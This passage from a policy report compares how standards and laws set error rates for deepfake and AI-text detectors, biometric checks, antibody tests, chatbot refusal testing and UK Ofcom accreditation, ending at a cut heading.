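ZFIDA also calls for plain accuracy. With the minimum numbers for still images, 25,000 fakes and 5,000 real faces, a tool that flagged every image as fake would be 83% accurate.

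**The mix of easy and hard fakes.** The standard controls how hard the test is, which few others do. Testers first run several existing detectors on the fakes. In the final set, 30% should be fakes to which 80% of the detectors give a risk score above 0.8, 50% should be fakes that score between 0.3 and 0.7, and 20% should be fakes that score below 0.2, which most detectors would take for real. This stops a vendor from passing the test with only old, obvious fakes. But the mix depends on which detectors the testers choose, and it has to change as those detectors improve, so the same 85% detection rate would reflect a different ability three years later.

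**Robustness as relative loss.** For robustness, the standard compares accuracy on altered items with accuracy before the alteration:

loss = |accuracy after − accuracy before| ÷ accuracy before

A smaller loss counts as better. A tool that falls from 98% to 88% loses about 10%, while one that falls from 60% to 57% loses 5%. The second tool looks more robust, even though it performs far worse both before and after. Because the formula ignores the sign, an improvement also counts as a loss. The standard uses the same formula for generalisation, meaning performance on new kinds of fakes.

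The altered material also has a gap, because all of it is fake. The standard lists eight alterations, including blur, noise, compression and deliberate attack, and requires 5,000 videos and 5,000 images for each. A tool that treated every blurred face as fake would do very well on this material, but it would wrongly flag customers with poor cameras. Vendors can also skip the robustness and generalisation tests, because the standard makes only the accuracy and speed tests mandatory.

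The tool then receives one of five grades. The lowest requires it to "basically" meet the mandatory items. The third requires some results to be at an "industry-leading" level, the fourth most of them, and the fifth all of them. No grade sets a numerical threshold, so a tester can't fail a tool for catching too few fakes. The upper grades also depend on how competitors perform, so if every product on the market were poor, the best of them could still earn the top grade.

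### Test methods that leave the limit to others

An international standard in preparation, ISO/IEC AWI 26655, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, deliberately separates the test method from the limit a tool must meet. It covers how to test tools that spot deepfakes in face or voice recognition systems and how to report the results. It leaves out the detection mechanisms themselves and the security of the system as a whole. "AWI" stands for approved work item, an early stage, and the working group has prepared a draft.

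According to a proposal on the British Standards Institution's page *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, evaluation standards for tools that detect such attacks are "notably lacking". The proposed standard is meant to provide consistent datasets, metrics and test protocols so that buyers can compare products. A law could then refer to the standard for the test method and set the error rate itself. The standard would cover only biometric systems, so a school or newspaper could not rely on it for essays or news photographs.

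TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, consulted on guidelines for detecting AI-generated content from 24 June to 6 July 2025 and adopted them on 28 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. The guidelines give technical recommendations on designing, using and testing detectors for text, images, audio and video. Their main purpose is to help platforms find content that China's labelling rules call "suspected".

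In February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a framework for evaluating detection tools against real threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. Ministers plan to use it to "set clear expectations for industries" on detection standards. The Home Office runs the work with other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, according to the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*. Neither announcement gives an error rate. Testing before setting expectations is sensible because the results will show officials which limits the tools can meet, but there is a risk that the limits will simply match what vendors already achieve.

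NIST sets no pass mark either. Its text evaluations rank detectors mainly by AUC and by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a detector's stated probability and the truth. Unlike AUC, the Brier score depends on how accurate those probabilities are. For example, a detector that gives every human text 0.90 and every AI text 0.95 has a perfect AUC, but at a decision threshold of 0.5 it would flag every human text. The pilot also reported the detection rate at a 10% false positive rate, a setting as loose as the one ZFIDA recommends. NIST's programme now includes an image watermark challenge, and the agency lists image and audio challenges to follow.

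Academic contests use other measures. PAN's 2026 contest, *Text Watermarking*, multiplies a score for how well watermarking preserves the text by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of unmarked texts that the decoder doesn't flag. A decoder that catches 80% of marked texts with no false positives has the same balanced accuracy, 90%, as one that catches all of them but wrongly flags 20% of unmarked texts. PAN also publishes the counts of each kind of error, so a regulator could work out the false positive rate. The benchmark from JPEG Trust, an image-standards project, measures robustness by the bit error rate, which doesn't measure how often the decoder finds a watermark in an unmarked photograph.

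### Workado and the 98% claim

Where no law sets a limit, an authority can still hold a vendor to its own advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in April 2025 with Workado, which sold an AI text detector advertised as 98% accurate. In independent testing on general-purpose content, the tool was 53% accurate, little better than guessing if half the texts were AI-made. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

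Workado had claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The complaint relied on section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The order, which became final in August, bars Workado from advertising its detectors' accuracy without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed. The company must also notify its customers (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*).

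A small test can disprove such a claim of 98% accuracy. A tool that accurate would make five or more errors in 50 texts only about three times in a thousand, while a tool that is 53% accurate would make about 23 errors. A regulator with 50 well-chosen texts could have caught the exaggeration, but proving a 0.1% false positive rate takes thousands of texts.

The order sets no minimum accuracy for detectors. Workado could lawfully sell the same tool as 53% accurate if it had the evidence, and the FTC has no number to test if a vendor advertises none. How much evidence a vendor needs is also unclear. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the developing standard for AI performance claims to call for information about how a company trained and tested its model. To claim a 1% false positive rate safely, a vendor would do well to keep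 a record of tests on at least 299 genuine items of the kind its customers check, none of them wrongly flagged.

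## Rules that fix error rates in numbers

Rules in other fields already specify error rates, and some of them cover deepfakes. The closest precedents are rules for online identity checks. Rules on Covid antibody tests and on Chinese chatbots' refusals are less closely related to media detection, but the same problem arises in both because a product can avoid one kind of error by making more of the other.

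### Faces, identity documents and forged media

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply to services that check who somebody is, for example before that person opens an account with a US federal agency. In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two. The guidelines limit errors at most steps:

| What the service checks | Fraud it may let through | Honest applicants it may get wrong |
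|---|---|---|
| Whether the selfie matches the document's photo | 1 impostor in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Whether the applicant is already enrolled under another name | No limit | 1 false match in 1,000 searches |
| Whether the camera sees a live person, not a mask or a screen | Under 7% of attempts | No separate limit |
| Whether the identity document is genuine | 10% | 10% |
| Whether somebody has forged or manipulated the media | No limit | No limit |

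NIST requires services to test for forged media and disclose some of the results, but it does not set a maximum error rate. A service must check everything applicants submit for signs of manipulation, and must test its software on available forgeries and on genuine media to estimate its error rates. Organisations that rely on the service can ask which kinds of forgery it tested and what share the software missed, but the service does not have to tell them the false positive rate. NIST describes the generative tools that attackers use as "increasingly effective and available". This may be why it sets no limit, since one based on today's forgeries would soon be out of date.

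NIST also requires the service to use one decision threshold for everyone, and no group defined by sex, age or skin tone may have an error rate more than 25% higher than the overall rate. If a face matcher wrongly rejects 0.6% of all users, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of any group. A similar rule for text detectors would prohibit the hypothetical tool described earlier, which wrongly flags 0.6% of all students but 10% of a minority.

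Independent laboratories or research institutions must periodically test the face matching, and the service must publish the results. For document checks, NIST only recommends independent testing.

### FIDO's certification tests

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways of signing in without passwords, certifies the face and fingerprint readers in people's devices. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) set four levels:

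| Level | People tested | Wrong person accepted | Right person rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

A later clause in the same document assigns the 1% limit to levels 1 and 1+ and the 0.01% limit to levels 2 and 2+. That assignment doesn't fit the number of people tested, so the table is probably right. Still, the conflict shows that even a numerical rule can leave a manufacturer unsure what it has to achieve.

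A product passes only if the upper end of the 80% confidence interval for its error rate is under the limit. If the interval leaves out 10% at each end, a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes at most about one time in ten, compared with one in twenty under the 95% standard used in the last section. The looser standard requires fewer test items. For a 1% limit, 230 independent trials without an error are enough, instead of 299. FIDO expects manufacturers to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail because of an unlucky test.

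The rate of wrong matches can be tested with few people because any two people make a trial. The laboratory compares one person's sample with another person's enrolled face or finger, so 25 people provide 300 pairs and 245 people provide 29,890. Because the pairs overlap, FIDO's procedure estimates the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the results. Each photograph or essay gives a detector only one trial, so proving a false positive rate of 0.01% for a media detector takes about 30,000 genuine items.

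At levels 1 and 2, the outside laboratory tests only whether the rate meets the 1% limit. The manufacturer has to document its own evidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, which requires a larger test at its own expense.

FIDO has changed its error limits several times. A 2017 draft allowed products to reject 3% of genuine users, and the limit is now 5% or 7%, depending on the level. The limit on accepted spoofs fell from 20% for most kinds of spoof in 2018 to 7% in 2020, and FIDO added an easier 15% level in 2021. In 2023 it added deepfake videos to the spoofs that laboratories must try.

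### Injected deepfakes and the 15% ceiling

A fraudster can bypass the camera by feeding a deepfake straight into the data stream, for instance through a virtual webcam program. In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published a test method for these "injection attacks", *Biometric data injection attack detection*. The document is provisional, with an initial life of three years. After two years, CEN asks its members whether it can become a full European standard.

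The method has become known for its limit on wrongly rejected users. iProov (2026), which sells face verification, writes that the specification requires a rate of 15% or less, and reports 1.3% for its own product. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a proposal for an international standard with the same scope and structure, requires a product to match the rejection rate declared in its own security documentation and only recommends a maximum of 15%. The laboratory measures the rate on at least 300 legitimate attempts, so at 15% it could accept 45 wrong rejections in 300 attempts.

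Even this loose ceiling on wrong rejections is useful, because a product could otherwise resist every attack by rejecting everybody. The ISO/IEC proposal notes that too many wrong rejections could discredit the security results.

The proposal sets no permitted success rate for the attacks. At the middle of its three levels, the laboratory spends 25 working days trying at least ten kinds of fake, injected in at least two ways. The product fails if any attack works and the laboratory can repeat it, unless the attack was harder than the level covers. To measure difficulty, the laboratory adds up points for the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge needed to develop the attack and to repeat it.

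An attack scores 21 points if an expert with specialised software needs two days for each stage and uses only public information and photos from social media. A product tested at the middle level has to withstand attacks of up to 39 points, so it fails if this attack succeeds. A successful attack worth 40 points or more counts as a residual risk, and the product can still pass. A rule on watermark removal could use a similar scale, because it describes the attacker in terms that a laboratory can check.

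### Covid antibody tests on sale before the figures

Antibody tests show whether someone has had Covid. On 16 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers sell them without its review. Manufacturers only had to validate their own tests, notify the FDA and follow some labelling rules, according to *Big Changes in FDA’s Serology/Antibody Testing Requirements* (2020), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The trade publication MD+DI reports that 37 tests were on the market at the end of March and about 164 a month later. Some tests relied on falsified data or made false claims, according to *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021).

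The FDA changed the policy on 4 May, giving manufacturers ten business days to apply for emergency authorisation and submit their validation data. It also published minimum figures for sensitivity, which is the detection rate among people who have had the disease, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* (Shah and Shuren, 2020), written by two senior FDA officials, calls these figures "recommendations". FDA reviewers therefore used them as a benchmark, and missing them did not in itself break a law.

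Shah and Shuren also warn that even a good test can produce as many false positives as true ones when few of the people tested have had Covid. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, this happens when about 5% have had it. Some people might therefore need a second test, and the officials advise against relying on one result alone.

Some poor tests remained in use after the change. The FDA said it would remove a test from its public list if the manufacturer failed to apply in time. By 1 February 2021 it had removed 225 tests from the list, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 companies on import alert, according to Medical Device Network (2021). Two officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, said that with hindsight the FDA would not have allowed sales without review.

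### Refusal rates for Chinese chatbots

China's safety standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, limits how often a chatbot answers questions it should refuse and how often it refuses questions it should answer. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

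The main text of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. Read literally, this makes a single mistake a breach. But under an appendix of reference methods, testers draw at least 300 questions from each of two banks, and the service passes if it refuses at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones. In the Chinese original, each bank has at least 500 questions and is updated at least once a month.

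The permitted questions cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. Without them, a company could do very well on the forbidden questions by having its chatbot refuse anything on these subjects.

A rule for detectors should avoid two weaknesses of this test. First, the result depends on the measured rate with no margin for chance, so a chatbot that really refuses only 93% of forbidden questions still passes that part about one time in ten. Second, the test averages over topics. The forbidden bank needs only 20 questions on each of 17 topics. If a bank of 500 has exactly 20 on one topic, a chatbot could answer all of those, refuse everything else, and usually pass with a refusal rate of 96% across the bank. FIDO avoids this second problem when it certifies face checks for remote identity verification by limiting successful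 spoofs to 7% for each kind of spoof as well as 4% overall.

Companies can use the Chinese methods to assess themselves, and the authorities and outside evaluators can also use them. In its introduction, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid pace of model releases in China. The standard also requires labels on generated images and videos, but for those it refers to the national labelling rules, which set no error rate.

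### What would carry over to media detection

**Limiting both errors at one setting** is the easiest feature to copy. Under FIDO's rules, manufacturers choose a decision threshold before testing, and the laboratory measures both errors at that threshold. A law on media detectors could require the same. It would also need a rule for items that a tool declines to judge. FIDO counts a failure to capture a usable sample as a rejection of a genuine user. NIST divides errors on identity documents by the number of documents processed, so a service could improve its rates by turning away blurred photos. FIDO's approach is better for media detectors, because the provider decides which files its tool declines.

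**A stable target** is harder to find when opponents adapt, and FIDO, ISO/IEC and NIST rely less on a fixed error rate the more actively they do. FIDO's 0.01% limit on wrong matches covers strangers who make no effort to look like the user. Its limits on deliberate spoofs are 700 to 1,500 times looser. For injected deepfakes, the ISO/IEC proposal replaces the rate with a search for repeatable attacks, and NIST sets no limit.

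Media detection has both stable and changing targets. Genuine photographs and human essays change slowly, and their makers are not trying to set off a detector. A limit on false positives therefore resembles FIDO's limit on wrong matches, although it would not cover forged watermarks. A provider's own unaltered, watermarked output is also fairly stable, because the provider controls both the mark and the decoder. When a forensic detector misses AI-generated content, the error is more like a successful spoof, since each new generator is a new kind of attack. A limit on these misses would have to name the generators, as FIDO names kinds of spoof, and apply to each separately.

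**Knowing the right answer** is simple in a FIDO test because the laboratory recruits the participants and knows who they are. In the Chinese test, whoever writes a question decides which bank it belongs in. A laboratory testing a media detector can take its own photographs and generate its own fakes, so it knows which content is wholly genuine and which is wholly AI-made. But there is no agreed answer for a human text that AI has lightly edited, so until the law defines "altered", a numerical limit can cover only the clear cases.

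Governments or industry could set up an outside tester fairly quickly. Relying on manufacturers' own validation is risky, as the antibody tests showed. When US government scientists independently checked some of them, a "concerning number" performed poorly. According to Fierce Biotech, this was the first time the federal government had itself evaluated a diagnostic product to help FDA reviewers. The EU Code still lets providers use their own benchmarks. Vendors may not want to hand over their software, but FIDO has a workable procedure for software-only products. The vendor delivers the product in a sealed environment that only the laboratory can use during the test, and the vendor never receives the test images.

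A rule that sets an error rate should include a way to revise it, because both tools and attacks improve. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened its limit on wrong matches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 as the technology improved. The FDA rewrote its policy in seven weeks. A figure written into California's act would stay there until the legislature amended it, so a statute would do better to name a body that sets the figure. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act already allows for this by referring to the state of the art as technical standards may reflect it.

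### Whether an imperfect number is better than none

The main argument for a numeric limit is that vague wording lets a company declare itself compliant. Under the EU Code, a provider can call almost any error rate "low". Even a loose limit on false positives, such as the 10% that NIST allows for identity documents, would rule out some tools. Of the five free text detectors compared earlier on manuscripts by non-native writers, four wrongly flagged between 25% and 99.9% of them. The best commercial video tool on the 2024 deepfake collection would also fail, with a false positive rate of about 21%.

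Numerical targets can also help buyers. In ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*, Akif Khan of the research firm Gartner argues that sensible targets and thresholds would help show which identity-checking vendors meet the new requirements.

The antibody tests don't isolate the effect of minimum accuracy figures, so they are weaker evidence for this view than they appear. On 4 May 2020 the FDA introduced the figures together with a duty to apply for authorisation, while government laboratories were also testing products. The officials said they regretted allowing sales without review. Minimum figures that nobody checked might have done little to stop companies that were already falsifying data.

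A strict requirement could also leave people with nothing to use. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA did not allow laboratories to offer their own tests for the virus without authorisation, and relied on a single test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That test was flawed, and laboratories had no alternative ready, according to FDA Law Blog's *All Too Few (Two Year Version)* (2022), written by lawyers who represent the industry. A false positive limit for detectors carries less of this risk, because an operator can usually meet it by raising the decision threshold and accepting more misses. Adding a strict limit on misses could leave no tool on the market.

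Another objection is that companies will do just enough to meet a limit. Whether they do depends partly on how the test decides who passes. FIDO's confidence rule pushes manufacturers well below the limit, while a chatbot exactly at China's 95% limit passes the test on forbidden questions more than half the time. A very loose limit has little effect on quality either way. The 15% limit only stops a vendor from passing the attack tests by rejecting a large share of its users. It does not separate good products from mediocre ones, since iProov's 1.3% is less than a tenth of that limit.

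A numerical limit on error rates is most useful where the target is stable and a tester can know the right answer. Even an imperfect limit would close the loophole in the phrase "low error rates" for false positives on genuine content and for a provider's failures to detect its own unaltered, watermarked output, provided that the company does not choose the test content. NIST's duty to test and disclose is a safer model for a forensic detector's misses, because a tool that met a limit on last year's generators could give buyers false confidence about this year's. That duty would be stronger if it also covered false positive rates and required publication. NIST already publishes false positive rates for face matching.

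## Rules that demand accuracy without a number

A legislature can also require accuracy without setting a number and let a regulator or the companies decide how much is enough, as the EU AI Act does for marking AI output. UK and EU lawmakers have done the same for software that looks for illegal posts, checks users' ages or scans private messages. Those rules don't concern AI-made media, but the software they cover can produce false positives and false negatives, just as AI-content detectors can.

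### Accredited technology under the UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, issue a Technology Notice ordering a social media or search company to use "accredited" technology against terrorism content or child sexual abuse content. For child sexual abuse content, the notice can cover private messages, although ministers said this use would wait until feasible technology existed. Ofcom can accredit only products that meet minimum standards of accuracy. The Act doesn't define accuracy. The Secretary of State, a government minister, approves and publishes the standards after taking Ofcom's advice.

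Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) on its advice ran from 16 December 2024 to 10 March 2025. In February 2026 Ofcom told Parliament that it had issued no notices and could not issue any until the standards existed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. Ofcom published its advice on 8 May. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, nearly three years after the Act became law. ("CSEA" stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) Ofcom also needs a working accreditation scheme before it can order anyone to use an accredited product.

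### Why Ofcom rejected fixed limits

In the consultation, Ofcom considered asking the minister to set numerical limits, such as 95% precision (positive predictive value) and 75% recall (detection rate). It decided against such limits for four reasons, some of which also apply to media detectors.

Ofcom's strongest reason for not setting a numerical limit was that nobody had tested these products under comparable conditions, so nobody knew what they could achieve. If the limit were too high, Ofcom would have no product to accredit, and if it were too low, poor products would pass. Ofcom also found no precedent for an agreed accuracy standard for this technology "or any other technology". That claim is too broad, because the FIDO Alliance had been certifying fingerprint and face readers against numerical limits for years. One respondent pointed Ofcom to NIST's evaluations of face recognition.

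Ofcom also argued that a figure means little without the dataset behind it, because a product with 75% precision on one dataset may do much worse on another. Precision does depend on the share of test items that are illegal. If half are illegal, a product that just meets a requirement of 95% precision and 75% recall wrongly flags 3.9% of the lawful items. If 1% are illegal, it can wrongly flag only 0.04%, about a hundredth of that rate.

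But the example is a weak argument against numbers in general, because a rule can limit the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on the mix. The text detectors that did worse on web pages than on benchmarks show that this rate still depends on which lawful items the tester picks, but a rule can deal with that by specifying the test material.

The other two reasons concern how companies use the products. When Ofcom accredits a product, it doesn't know which service will have to use it or whether human moderators will check its flags. Some companies choose settings that catch nearly everything and rely on reviewers to discard the false positives. A strict limit on false positives would exclude those products, even if the product and reviewers together made few mistakes. Ofcom also feared that separate limits for each technology, type of harm and setting would be unmanageable.

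A rule could instead limit the errors that remain after human review. That might be fair for public posts, provided the platform leaves a post up until a reviewer has looked at it. But a stranger would read a wrongly flagged private message before anyone could correct the mistake, and the limit would not count that harm.

### Limits that move with the market

Ofcom saw some value in what it called benchmarked thresholds. Ofcom or a contractor would run similar products on the same data and use the results to calculate the figures a product had to reach. The minister would approve the calculation method, and Ofcom could then update the figures as products improved. Ofcom proposed ten priority categories, each pairing terrorism or child sexual abuse with hashes (digital fingerprints of known files), images, text, web addresses or video.

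This would have kept the standard up to date and produced comparable error rates. But the best of several poor products could still pass, as with the upper grades in ZFIDA's standard for fake-face detectors. The approach also leaves open how many wrong flags the public should accept, because the figure depends only on what vendors can do.

Ofcom left independent testing out of its final advice. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory testing "for now", citing legal, technical and cost concerns. Ofcom writes in its impact assessment that it wanted standards "no higher than is necessary", partly to reduce the risk that no product would qualify.

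### An audit that grades the evidence

The advice recommends an audit instead. The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) group objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Developers answer questions about each objective and submit evidence. Ofcom or its appointee gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. The points are converted to a score out of 100.

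| What Ofcom scores | Pass mark proposed in December 2024 | Pass mark in the May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| The objective on performance metrics | None of its own | 80 |
| Each other objective | None of its own | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 50 | 60 |
| Overall | 60 | 60 |

An 80 in this table is a grade for evidence, not an 80% detection rate. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate.

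Developers do need a good deal of evidence to reach the higher pass mark for performance metrics. Ofcom gives five illustrative questions for that objective, on overall error rates, difficult cases, performance over time, different kinds of input and confidence scores. A developer needs 20 of the 25 points, which means full marks on at least four of the five questions. To get full marks on the first, the developer must provide independently verified results and break down its false positives by type of content and, where relevant, by language.

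A developer with full marks on the other four questions would still reach 80 with no points on the question about error rates. Ofcom calls the false positive rate a mandatory metric, so an assessor would probably refuse to accredit a product without one, but the scoring formula doesn't require that refusal. Ofcom presents these questions only as examples, so the final ones may differ.

The audit can also rank a less accurate product above a more accurate one. A developer that documents a 2% false positive rate with large, varied, independently verified tests could earn full marks, while one whose product has a true rate of 0.01% but only a small in-house study might score 20. The objective does require results showing that the product can detect the content and suits its intended environment, so an assessor could reject the 2% product, but the draft doesn't specify what rate would be too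 high.

The UK draft has two advantages over the EU Code of Practice on AI-generated content. It requires every developer to report a false positive rate, and someone other than the developer grades the evidence. Under the Code, signatories choose their own metrics and, for now, their own benchmarks.

But most of the figures would still come from the developer. Ofcom's consultation had warned that self-certification was unlikely to be robust, citing research on "contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting" in machine-learning results. In its response, the National Crime Agency suggested that testers use the same datasets for every technology. Ofcom replied that even if it prescribed a dataset, it could not easily tell whether a developer had run the test honestly. That is a good reason to have a laboratory run the test, as FIDO does.

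Ofcom would look at accuracy again before ordering a company to use a product. It must obtain an expert's report on the service, would expect to consider the product's false positive rate, and may commission tests of the product on that service. Ofcom would therefore decide how many errors are acceptable late in the process, in a case about one company, so a developer could not know in advance what figure it would accept.

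### "Highly effective" age checks

The same Act requires services that allow pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom doesn't accredit these tools. Its guidance gives four criteria:

- **Technical accuracy** is how well the method determines age under test conditions.
- **Robustness** is how well it does so in real use, including when people try to get round it.
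- **Reliability** is whether the results are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness** is whether the method avoids or minimises bias between groups.

The guidance sets no figure for any of them, but it lists methods that can be highly effective, such as matching a face to a photo ID, and methods that cannot, such as asking users to state their age. The list gives services more certainty than the adjectives alone, though a well-chosen method can still work badly.

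The Act's test covers both the kind of check and how a service uses it, so the decision threshold matters. Suppose software estimates age from a face, and its estimates are normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of three years. A service could let in anyone whose estimated age is at least 18, or it could require an estimate of at least 25 and ask everyone else for other proof.

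| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds let in | 20-year-olds turned away | 30-year-olds turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 5% |

The software is the same in both rows. Only the second setting could plausibly count as highly effective at keeping children out, and it is tolerable for adults only because they can prove their age another way. A law on AI detectors could borrow this wording, since a good detector with a badly chosen threshold also harms people. The law would also need to provide for a second means of proof, which a photographer with a genuine picture may not have.

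Enforcement has been easiest where regulators don't have to measure anything. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding information request. Later that month it opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, had met its duties to keep children from pornographic content. If a case depends on how well an existing check works, Ofcom will have to decide how many children can get past a check that still counts as "highly effective".

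### Errors as low as possible

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of electronic messages. Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exception that let email and messaging providers voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. A 2024 amendment moved the exception's expiry date from August 2024 to 3 April 2026.

The regulation required the technology to be reliable enough to limit errors as far as possible, and required providers to correct the consequences of any errors without delay. Providers also had to publish annual reports that included the number and ratio of false positives for each technology.

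A provider can always reduce wrong flags by raising the decision threshold and missing more illegal material. The regulation set no minimum share of that material for the provider to detect, so "as far as possible" was not necessarily stricter than a numerical limit, even though it sounds stricter.

The reported errors were also hard to interpret. If a provider scans a billion messages, its software flags 10,000, and reviewers find that 100 of those flags are wrong, then 1% of the flags are wrong, but the false positive rate is about one in ten million. The two figures count the same 100 errors, yet they differ by a factor of 100,000. Neither measures how much illegal material the software missed, which reviewers can't learn by looking only at flagged messages.

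The Commission had this kind of difficulty when it reviewed the regulation in December 2023. Companies had not reported uniformly, so their figures were not necessarily comparable. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion. It also said it had no indication that the scanning was disproportionate, but this is weak reassurance because incomplete error reports would be unlikely to reveal a problem.

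### Publishing error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish, in regular transparency reports, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools they use to moderate content, but it sets no limit on that rate. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language, which can reveal poor accuracy in one language that an average would hide. The duty would cover a forensic detector if a platform used it to enforce rules on AI-made posts.

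The article doesn't define an error rate, so platforms can publish very different figures for equally good tools. In a hypothetical example, a tool checks a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. It removes 8,000 of those, misses 2,000, and wrongly removes 2,000 acceptable posts. Users appeal some of the wrong removals and win 300 times.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
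| Wrong decisions among all posts | 4,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed | 2,000 of 990,000 | 0.2% |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% |
| Removals that were wrong | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |

A platform could honestly publish any of these figures. The first is low mainly because few posts break the rules. The last depends heavily on how easy it is to appeal, so a platform could lower it by hiding the appeal button.

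The Commission has since prescribed common templates for the reports, which should make the figures easier to compare. The figures are still not fully comparable, even with a shared formula, because platforms have different rules, receive different content and decide for themselves which decisions were correct. A platform that checks a random sample of everything it left up will also find misses that a platform checking only its removals cannot find.

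The figures may still be used outside the EU. Google suggested that Ofcom align accreditation with metrics that platforms already report under the Digital Services Act, and Ofcom agreed that these could be useful evidence. If they are used that way, a company's choice of denominator in an EU report could affect its score in a UK audit.

### What flexible wording gains and loses

A regulator that can revise a list of audit questions could revise a number just as easily. This weakens the usual argument for wording without a number, which is that it keeps up with technology by letting a regulator expect more each year without asking the legislature for a new figure. The FDA added figures for antibody tests in seven weeks, while the UK took more than 20 months to get from consultation to published standards, and Ofcom's draft of those standards contains no error limit.

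A better argument for leaving out a number is that it would be falsely precise. Ofcom points out that there is no universally accepted definition of terrorism, so people may reasonably disagree about whether flagging a post was an error, as they may with a lightly edited essay. An error limit of 0.1% would look exact, but whether a tool met it would depend on how the tester labelled the disputed cases. This argument does not rule out a limit for clear cases, such as wholly genuine photographs.

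Flexible wording also moves the choice between false positives and misses away from elected lawmakers. In the UK, Parliament required minimum standards, a minister approves the scoring framework, and Ofcom writes the questions, which are not part of the standards. The process has been open, with Ofcom publishing its proposals, many of the responses and its replies, and the minister answers to Parliament. But no one has to state at any stage how many people may be wrongly flagged.

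Without a required number, courts have little basis for judging whether a tool is accurate enough. The lawyer Graham Smith raises this problem in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025), about separate Ofcom proposals that would have large platforms assess automated detection tools and, where appropriate, use them. Ofcom called one measure "principles-based". Smith objects that it describes a process for evaluating and configuring tools without setting concrete parameters, although human rights law requires restrictions on free expression to be clear and certain. A user whose lawful post was removed by such a tool could argue that the company had evaluated the tool carelessly, but could not point to an error rate that the tool had exceeded.

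Judges regularly apply words such as "reasonable", and their decisions gradually clarify what those words mean. That takes a steady supply of cases, and Ofcom had issued no Technology Notices by February 2026. Until it issues some, companies have to guess what the wording requires, and the cautious guess differs from one to another.

The FTC could act against Workado because the company had advertised an accuracy figure, which suggests a simpler remedy for laws that set no numerical limit. Such a law could require every provider to publish its false positive and miss rates at the decision threshold it uses, and could define the calculation and the test material. An authority could then check those figures on a few hundred files of its own. Providers would still choose their own figures, but they could be held to them.

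## When no tool can meet the requirement

An accuracy requirement that no tool can meet has different effects depending on whether the law restricts the use of tools or requires them. If a university may accuse students only on the evidence of detectors that pass a test, and none passes, its staff go back to judging essays without detectors. But Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act require companies to supply working tools, so a standard beyond current technology would put every provider in breach. Legislators, regulators, companies and courts have all had to deal with such standards, but they have rarely led to repeal.

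### The duty shrinks

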